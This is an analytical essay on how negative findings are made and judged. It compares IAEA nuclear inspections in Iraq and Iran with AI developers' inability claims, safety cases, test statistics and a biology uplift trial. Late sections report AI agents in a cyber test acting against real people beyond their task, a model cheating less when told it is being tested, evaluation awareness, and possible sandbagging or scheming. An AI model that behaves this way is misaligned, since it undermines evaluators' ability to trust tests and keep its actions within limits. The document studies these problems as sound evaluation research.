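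In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. They had high confidence both that Iraq was continuing its nuclear program and that they were not detecting parts of its weapons programs. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon, or enough material for one, but was likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not find a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons.

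The judgement about the bomb combines a negative finding, a forecast, a probability and a level of confidence. A reader cannot tell whether the moderate confidence applies to the finding that Iraq had no weapon in 2002 or to the forecast that it would have one five years later. The high confidence that parts of the programs were escaping detection is stranger, because analysts would need independent evidence that those parts existed. Analysts also had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear program, and they were wrong.

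The late 2007 estimate on Iran was better. It explained its terms at the front and warned that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong. It judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with only moderate confidence that the program had not restarted by the middle of 2007. The lower confidence makes sense because a halt may leave traces such as orders and complaints, whereas a failure to restart has to be inferred largely from a lack of evidence. The IAEA's 2015 assessment broadly agreed with the estimate about 2003.

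The public argument over the 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran was mostly about the word "halted". A footnote defined the weapons program as weapon design and secret uranium work. This excluded the declared enrichment plants, which were still running and which many governments considered the main danger. Iran's president called the estimate a victory. The definition was clear enough, but it should have been in the main text, next to the word "halted".

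Congress required common standards for analysis in 2004, after the failure over Iraq, and the director of national intelligence issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. A 2015 revision defined "remote" as a probability of 1 to 5%, "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%, and "unlikely" as 20 to 45%. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, a rule that the 2002 judgement about when Iraq would get a bomb would have broken.

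The IAEA has no scale that assigns probabilities to such words. In 1997 Blix called a second set of Iraqi facilities a "remote" possibility, which would mean at most 5% on the scale American analysts use today. ElBaradei's "highly unlikely" might mean up to 20%. Neither man was using that scale, and nobody can now say what numbers, if any, they had in mind.

### Should inspectors give numbers?

The best argument for numbers is that people read the same words very differently. Sherman Kent, who helped to build the CIA's system of estimates, recalled that in 1951 he and his colleagues agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he asked them afterwards what odds they meant, the answers ran from 20% to 80%. A number would also let others check the accuracy of such judgments over many cases, and would make it harder for a government to treat a small doubt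 as a large one.

There are substantial objections to the IAEA giving numerical probabilities. It cannot calculate its chance of detecting undeclared sites, so a figure such as 85% would be made up and would look more reliable than it is. To give the probability that a program exists, the agency would also have to assign different priors to its own member states. American analysts can do this because they work for one government, but if the IAEA rated Iran at 40% and Brazil at 2%, it would soon lose access to both.

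Published detection rates might also show a state that wanted to cheat where the search was weakest. Keeping the rates confidential would offer little protection, since Reuters and the Associated Press both saw the agency's confidential report on Iran the day it went to member states.

These objections apply mainly to stating the probability that a state has a program, and less to stating the chance that a search would have found a particular kind of program. Inspectors could report that they would very probably have noticed an enrichment plant with a thousand centrifuges, would have had perhaps an even chance of finding a small test workshop, and would probably have missed three people with a computer. They can base such estimates on their instruments and on trials with planted equipment, without judging anybody's intentions. Rough ranges would be enough, and would reveal little that a competent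 cheat had not already worked out.

It would also divide the work between inspectors and governments more clearly than the present arrangement does. Inspectors would estimate what their search could have missed. Governments would have to defend their own view of how suspicious the state was before the search, and would decide what risk to tolerate and what to do about it. The agency already makes part of the governments' judgment when it calls its lack of knowledge about Iran "a matter of proliferation concern", since how much to worry depends on the consequences as well as the evidence. Few would object in this case, because 440.9 kg of near-weapons-grade uranium is unaccounted for.

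### What a complete finding contains

A government should be able to learn seven things from a negative finding:

1. Scope: what exactly the inspectors did not find, and over what period.
2. Search: where they looked and by what methods.
3. Chance of detection: how likely they were to find it if it was there.
4. Limits on access: which places, people and records they could not reach.
5. Date: the day up to which the finding holds.
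6. Remaining doubt: what could still exist without contradicting it.
7. What would change it: the evidence that would strengthen or overturn it.

The March 2003 finding on Iraq does well by this standard, as the agency set it out in its April report.

| Element | What the IAEA gave | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Revival of the weapons program between 1998 and 2002, with weapon design treated separately; no definition of the smallest activity that would count | Mostly |
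| Search | Sites, samples, radiation surveys, interviews and purchasing records, plus a review of nearly 10,000 communications about import contracts | Yes |
| Chance of detection | Only a remark that the water survey could pick up medical isotopes | No |
| Limits on access | Few private interviews, none in Iraq's absence abroad under the Council's new powers, and only limited leads from other governments | Yes |
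| Date | 17 March 2003 | Yes |
| Remaining doubt | "A degree of uncertainty", with specific gaps on explosives and weapon design | Partly |
| What would change it | Two to three more months of work; no account of what would reverse the finding | Partly |

The most important omission is the probability of detection, because without it a reader cannot tell whether 237 inspections would have exposed a workshop with 50 centrifuges.

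Most of the other elements did appear, but they were spread over nine pages that came out after the war had started. In March, governments and newspapers had repeated only the phrase "no evidence or plausible indication", which conveys the scope and little else. Inspectors can write a summary short enough to quote in full, though they can't stop others from quoting them selectively. Based on the agency's own evidence, the summary might have read: "By 17 March we had inspected 148 locations and found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. We would probably have noticed large-scale enrichment, but could have missed a few people designing a weapon. Only two scientists spoke to us alone and unrecorded, and we need two to three more months."

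## Claims that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability

AI developers also make negative findings. Before releasing a model, a company may test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and then report that it could not. This is an inability claim, meaning that the model is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if a user wants it to and no safeguard prevents it.

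### Inability, safeguards and good behavior

A developer can also argue that a model could do harm but its safeguards prevent it, or that it could but reliably won't. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls these control and trustworthiness arguments. It focuses on inability arguments, which claim that the model lacks the capability to do harm, because they are the simplest and best understood, and because developers were already relying on them, often implicitly.

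Anthropic sells one of its Claude models under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. If the underlying model cannot help design a new pathogen, both versions are safe in that respect, but if it can, Fable's safety depends on its safeguards and Mythos's depends largely on who gets access.

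Filters can fail while the model stays the same. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters were off for 11 months. If the models had been unable to help with bioweapons, the missing filters would not have mattered.

A developer that relies on an inability claim also doesn't have to predict how attackers will get around a filter, and doesn't risk annoying legitimate users by blocking their requests by mistake. But the claim holds only while the model lacks the capability, and companies are working hard to make their models more capable.

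### The 2024 template

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Goemans and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wrote a template for arguing that a model is too weak to add much to the danger of cyberattacks.

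The argument's main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template gives no number for "unacceptable", because Goemans and colleagues thought nobody could yet measure such risks reliably. They also left others to decide how much risk is acceptable, much as the IAEA left that judgement to the Security Council.

The developer starts by listing scenarios in which the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer must cover at least the easiest scenarios, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That assumption holds only if the same tasks are hard for models and people, which is often not the case.

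Developers can't test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so they choose tasks to stand in for the attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Developers should base the pass mark on how well people at each skill level do on the same tasks with only a web search. They also have to give reasons to think the tasks predict real-world ability.

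Testers then run the tasks, with the model working alone, under supervision or alongside a human user. They must show that they tried hard enough to bring out the model's best performance (elicitation) and that the model did not deliberately underperform (sandbagging). If the scores stay below the pass mark, the developer can infer that the model lacks the ability the tasks represent and therefore cannot enable the harm scenarios. This leads to the main claim, that the model poses no unacceptable risk from familiar kinds of attack.

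For unfamiliar kinds of attack, the developer may not know what to test. The template relies instead on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. The IAEA similarly wanted monitoring in Iraq to guard against anything its search had missed. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could occur faster than monitors can respond and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product. A developer cannot withdraw a model that it has published for anyone to download.

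Developers who use the template are meant to list the weak points in their argument, called "defeaters", openly. One defeater is that testers may choose tasks the model is bad at because the company wants to release it. Several steps in the template also rest on assumptions without evidence, such as that the developer has thought of every important reason a test might understate the model's ability.

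The template treats each claim as simply true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument. Suppose an argument has five steps, all of which must hold, and the developer is 90% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

If the steps are not independent, the probability that they all hold could be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. The model might still be harmless if a step failed, but the argument would no longer support that conclusion.

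### What has changed since 2024

Developers have since written safety cases for other dangers. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about a model acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out part of its argument as eight numbered claims, including that its "threat modeling is sufficient". It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from the start of development until its retirement. The 2024 template was mainly for the decision to release a model.

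The template's main example, which comes from cybersecurity, no longer fits current models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 on models that had reached the top level of OpenAI's own scale. A developer can hardly claim that such a model would be no use to a novice hacker, so it has to rely on safeguards or claim a more limited inability.

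Anthropic did both for Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026), published with the model on 22 September, describes the model's cyber safeguards and adds, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." This claim concerns something close to novel attacks, which Goemans and colleagues thought developers might be unable to test for in advance. As models improve, developers can claim inability only for the most advanced kinds of harm, where tests are hardest to design.

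### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both stealth and awareness of its own situation to do this, so showing that Gemini lacked either one was enough.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument, with little input from the company, and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found the argument more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, but much of what it lacked was basic information that a reader of any negative finding would need.

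Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere it had referred to incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said society should decide whether a given harm was severe. The reviewers thought the company had to specify the scale of harm it meant. For their own purposes, they set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

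They also could not tell which system the claim covered. "The model" might mean the language model alone or combined with tools, long-term memory and guardrails. This matters because a model that cannot do something by itself may be able to do it with the right tools.

The setting was also unclear. The safety case was for "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Search and Gmail. A mistake would be far more dangerous in the second case.

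The safety case gave no period of validity either. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals and assumes that any model it develops before the next test stays below the threshold. But some dangerous abilities also make a model a better product, so the company has commercial reasons to strengthen them. Barrett and colleagues wanted the company to specify what behavior would show that the safety case no longer held. An inability claim can go out of date, much like a count of Iran's uranium, but here the developer making the claim also causes the change.

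The reviewers' most serious objection is to the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. Google DeepMind supported this premise with the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It labeled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than the claim, made in a short paragraph, that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies.

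They offered two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 an erroneous software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both accidents show that a single bad change can do great damage if the usual checks fail. Someone who wanted to cause such damage might have to deceive colleagues only once.

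The safety case doesn't define severe harm, so readers can't tell whether the CrowdStrike failure refutes its premise or is irrelevant. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and Google DeepMind could reasonably reply that neither accident significantly harmed humanity.

Barrett and colleagues also asked whether the test results were more likely if Gemini lacked the abilities than if it had them, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio makes. They gave no numbers because their estimates would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the abilities on those tests, but gave only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in actual use, which is the claim the safety case needed.

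The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for that or only published it as research. If it was only research, some of the criticism is too harsh. The reviewers also set a very high standard, writing that nobody can accept the remaining risks while a safety case has unaddressed defeaters. Read strictly, this would rule out almost any inability claim, since someone can always think of another way a test might have missed something. A more practical rule would be to ask the developer how likely each defeater is and how bad the result would be.

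### From "unable to rule out" to "does not cross"

Anthropic has worded its findings on biological weapons in several ways since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to a summary of that model's *System card*, the company applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it was "unable to rule out" that Opus 4 could give the kind of help with weapons that called for them.

"Unable to rule out" means that Anthropic had not shown that the model couldn't provide this help, not that the model could. Given that doubt, the company treated the model as dangerous. "Ruled out" is a much stronger claim, because the developer has to be confident that its tests would have revealed the ability.

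Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of its system cards, the company put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. It still has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare experts the team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

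Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives three different accounts of whether the model passes the CB-1 threshold. The summary states that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In a later section, Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having done so. After presenting the test results, Anthropic concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. Anthropic applies the safeguards in any case, but someone who reads only the summary would think the company had established a dangerous capability, when it had mainly decided to assume one.

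Anthropic wrote that it had "determined" that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross" the CB-2 threshold, though the summary adds that it held this judgement "with some uncertainty". Its reasons were weaknesses it had seen in the model, including few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. A team relying on a model with these faults would still need an expert. Observed weaknesses like these are better evidence than a failure to find the capability, much as the poor state of Iraq's workshops was better evidence than a search that found nothing.

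Some of the other evidence weakened the case that the model lacks the capability. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell plans by biologists without the relevant specialty from plans by specialists when both groups had the model's help. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in that scenario. The exercise bears directly on whether a model can replace a specialist, but it was small and concerned defense, so it does not show that the model crosses CB-2. Anthropic also wrote that it was working to fix the model's overconfidence about its plans. Fixing it would make the model more useful to honest biologists, but would also remove one of the reasons for thinking the model safe.

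Three weeks later, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reasoned that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This reasoning is reasonable for any one model, but modest differences can add up over a series of models, so the company also needs to compare new models against a fixed baseline.

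In November Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's system card on another planning exercise, in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic wrote that the model was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision but asked what result would have led to the opposite decision. He also doubted that these methods would detect a sudden advance beforehand.

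His question matters because a negative finding means little if no realistic result could have led to a positive one. Some developers have tied their thresholds to test scores. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies but noted that only a few, such as xAI's and Magic's, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. A fixed score is easier to check but helps only if the test measures the capability in question.

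Anthropic had also changed the definition of CB-2 during 2026. The old threshold was whether a model could significantly help people trying to develop new weapons. The new wording was about substituting for scarce experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, an earlier commentary, Mowshowitz objected that this was strictly harder to meet and that the company's system card wrongly called the change a clarification. He was right that it was more than a clarification, because Anthropic thought that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, yet judged the model to be below CB-2. There may be good reasons for the new definition, but "does not cross" now rules out less than it would have before.

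### Who bears the burden of proof

Some current rules for AI developers count any remaining doubt against the developer, as the United States did with Iraq in 2003. Others require the doubt to be reported, as the IAEA did that year.

| Rule or practice | How it handles doubt | Closer 2003 position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on known weapons | Assumes the capability and adds safeguards | United States |
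| Anthropic on novel weapons | Weighs the evidence and reports some uncertainty | IAEA, except that Anthropic also makes the decision |
| OpenAI's planning since December 2025 | Assumes that new models can pose a "high" risk | United States |
| OpenAI's safety cases, November 2026 | Requires an argument for safety and a review before wider use | United States |
| EU Code of Practice | Requires a justification but no approval before release | United States on the burden, though doubt does not block release |

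OpenAI's assumption (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg) lets the company prepare safeguards without waiting for a test to show that a model is dangerous. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These rules put the burden on whoever wants the model to advance. They do not require an inability claim, since the company can also argue in a safety case that its safeguards are good enough.

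The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, agree to report why they consider each model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets these rules. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether its reports need updating. This would address one of the gaps that Barrett and colleagues found, because readers would know when to expect the next check.

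It is fairer to put the burden of proof on an AI developer than it was to put it on Iraq. Iraq could not recreate records it had burned in 1991, but a developer that still has its model can rerun the tests, try harder to bring out the model's abilities and let outsiders repeat the work. The consequences of failing are also much milder than the invasion Iraq faced. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability has to add safeguards or delay a release, which may cost it a lot of money and deprive some researchers of a useful tool.

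The standard of proof for AI systems is as vague as it was for Iraq in 2003. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* barred the release of a model with "High" capability until the company had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI's leadership decided whether to accept its internal safety group's recommendations. The Security Council never defined "credible assurance" either, but Iraq did not get to decide whether it had provided it. An AI developer profits if the answer is favorable, yet it usually runs most of the tests, writes the finding and decides what to do about the remaining doubt, which combines the roles of Iraq, the inspectors and the Council.

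Outside testers can help, but only if their role is clear. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic wrote that external testing of the model's ability to speed up AI research had "produced findings consistent with" its own conclusion that the model did not cross the relevant threshold. METR (2026), which did such testing over ten working days, said its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". METR drafted its own summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The phrase "consistent with" is accurate, but much weaker than saying that METR confirmed the conclusion.

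## How much a failed test says about what an AI system cannot do

A model that fails a dangerous task in every test might still succeed once in a thousand attempts. Testers choose the number of attempts and can count the successes, so unlike the inspectors in Iraq, they can calculate how strongly their result rules out a success rate that low. More attempts reduce the error due to chance but do little about other sources of error.

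### No successes in 520 attempts

Suppose a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent. It then fails all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which statisticians use to put an upper bound on the rate of something they looked for and never saw. After 520 failures and no successes, the bound is about 0.6%, or roughly one success in 174 attempts. If the true rate were any higher, 520 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

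Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide, warns that seeing no cases of a side effect does not show that a treatment can't cause it. It recommends asking how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

The bound is less comforting if an attacker can also make 520 attempts, because at a success rate of 0.57% the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can recognize a success. A hacker knows at once when a program has broken into a computer, but a novice who receives 519 faulty laboratory protocols and one good one may be unable to tell which one works.

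### How many clean prompts are enough

A developer often wants to show that a model's rate of harmful answers is acceptable, and not merely that it is below 0.6%. This means comparing two possible rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes 0.001 as the dangerous rate and 0.0005 as the acceptable one, and supposes that a model gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts, the number in a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. The likelihood ratio is

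$$\left(\frac{1 - 0.001}{1 - 0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

The more dangerous model would give no harmful answers in the test 59% of the time, and the safer one 77% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the dangerous one only from 50% to about 44% after a test with no harmful answers.

To get a likelihood ratio of $\tau$ or lower from a clean run, testers need at least

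$$n = \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}$$

prompts, where $p_u$ is the dangerous rate and $p_s$ the acceptable one. A ratio of 0.05 takes about 6,000 prompts in this example. The table gives some of Kaur's results for other rates, in each case with an acceptable rate half as high as the dangerous one.

| Dangerous rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
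|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The same 520 prompts are therefore good evidence about fairly common failures. If a 1% failure rate would be dangerous, a run with no failures cuts the odds that the system has that rate by a factor of nearly 14. For rare failures that could be catastrophic, Kaur thinks developers should stop looking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

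Kaur also derives the required ratio from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be $L$ times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is dangerous are $O_0$ before the test, the ratio has to be $1/(L\,O_0)$ or lower. With even odds and $L = 100$, that limit is 0.01, the last column of the table. Someone still has to choose $L$ and $O_0$, but they have to do so openly.

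These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark prompts usually aren't. Many are variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. If the prompts come in families of ten and the answers within a family have a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25, they provide about as much as 153.

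Most readers cannot do even the simplest of these calculations for a real model, because developers rarely publish the numbers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials.

Such a result also doesn't support a developer's claim that a model is unable to give harmful answers, because a model that refuses all 520 requests may be able to fulfill every one of them. Evidence of inability has to come from tests in which the model attempts the task, which usually means testing a version without the training or filters that make it refuse.

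An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no effect, so a small test can easily "find nothing". In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) instead start from the assumption that the model succeeds at least as often as some threshold rate, and the developer needs enough data to reject it. With no successes and a 5% risk of error, a threshold of 1% takes 299 trials and a threshold of 0.1% takes 2,995. A developer who makes ten such claims has ten chances to be wrong. One standard correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the 299 trials to 528 for each claim.

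Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning that the testers had run too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. The tests could not have established that the capabilities were absent at the rate in question, though the models may still have lacked them. Under this method, whoever claims that something is absent must prove it, as the United States demanded of Iraq, but an AI developer can calculate in advance how much evidence will be enough.

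### A trial with 153 novices

Developers mostly worry about what people could do with a model's help, and testing the model alone doesn't measure that. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to work alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI companies' safety filters were off.

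The participants attempted five tasks that together modeled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half.

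The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. In search terms, 36% is a low detection probability. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely, and learned only that the difference was not significant, should still put the probability of a doubling at about 40%. The actual counts lower that probability somewhat further, since the AI group did slightly worse.

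A separate analysis pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the study, which is a reason for caution, but other results also suggest some benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

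Whether this is reassuring depends on how much help would be dangerous. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers decide in advance the smallest effect that would worry them and then test whether the real effect is smaller, instead of reporting "no significant difference". They use a fivefold improvement as an example. The trial gives good evidence that these models did not make novices five times as likely to succeed, but it does not rule out a doubling, which is about what Hong and colleagues designed it to detect.

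The trial also can't fully separate what the models could do from what the participants got out of them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models contributed to the failures too, often by giving wrong DNA sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Including participants' mistakes with the software makes sense when judging the risk from untrained people working alone, but the trial is much less informative about the risk from someone with more skill or better tools.

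Hong and colleagues' result applies only to the models of mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available to the participants about two weeks before the study ended. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the companies had released newer models, and by that September Anthropic was treating its own models as able to give significant help with known weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

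A trial of this kind takes so long that newer models will nearly always have replaced the ones it tested by the time it ends. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to estimate how much a new model helps people from its scores on cheaper benchmarks. They would use past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to that help, and keep human trials for spot checks. This is sensible, but it needs many more trials than exist. The Cambridge trial also suggests that benchmark scores are only loosely related to how much a model helps, because the models it used had scored very well on biology benchmarks.

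### Errors that more attempts do not cure

In a 2024 cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Repeating the original test ten thousand times would have made the 5% figure more precise without showing what the model could do with better tools.

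*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that tests can establish a minimum level for a model's abilities but never a maximum. Nobody can reliably tell whether a test has brought out a model's full ability, so the paper does not treat a failed test on its own as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

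This is too pessimistic as a general rule, and they allow for an important exception. When the danger is misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at bringing out what a model can do. A developer can test a version without safety training or train a copy specifically for the dangerous task. Attackers can't do either unless they obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the model still fails these tests, an amateur is unlikely to do better with it, though a government with its own experts might, particularly if it has stolen the weights.

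Realistic testing can also be dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access in a cyber test because real attackers would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people, which was not part of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and restricted internet access before it resumed most of its work. The restrictions were clearly necessary, but a model tested with fewer tools than an attacker would give it may fail at tasks it could do for the attacker.

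A test may use the wrong tasks, because success at a safe substitute may not predict success at the harmful task it stands in for. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking how well each substitute predicts performance on other, similar tasks before relying on it. This would help, though inferring performance on the harmful task from harmless ones will always involve some guesswork. A test can be wrong in either direction. The biology benchmarks seem to have overstated how much the models would help novices, while the first buffer overflow test greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do.

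A model may also fail a test because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with the dangerous capability would recognize the test and hold back throughout. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that the model has the capability can then never get below about 9%, whether the testers use 500 prompts or five million, because a model that holds back throughout will fail them all. Inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem with scientists who all feared the same government.

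One way to keep a model from holding back on a test is to train it on the task until it performs as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work where testers have examples of correct answers, such as known software vulnerabilities, but not for discoveries that no human has made. This limit is a problem for developers, who now mainly claim that their models can't produce novel weapons or attacks.

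Sandbagging requires a model to notice that it is being tested, and recent models often do. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs of one pre-release AISI test. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), cites Anthropic's inspection of the same model's internal workings. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit, the inspection linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains, with some justification, that Anthropic said little about how this awareness had changed the model's behavior.

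In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The comparison used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

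These results suggest that some models can tell tests from ordinary use and act differently, which sandbagging would require. They don't show a model hiding an ability, because a model that cheats less when it is aware of a test may be trying just as hard at the task. In the limitations of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might be aware of tests more often, than it believes.

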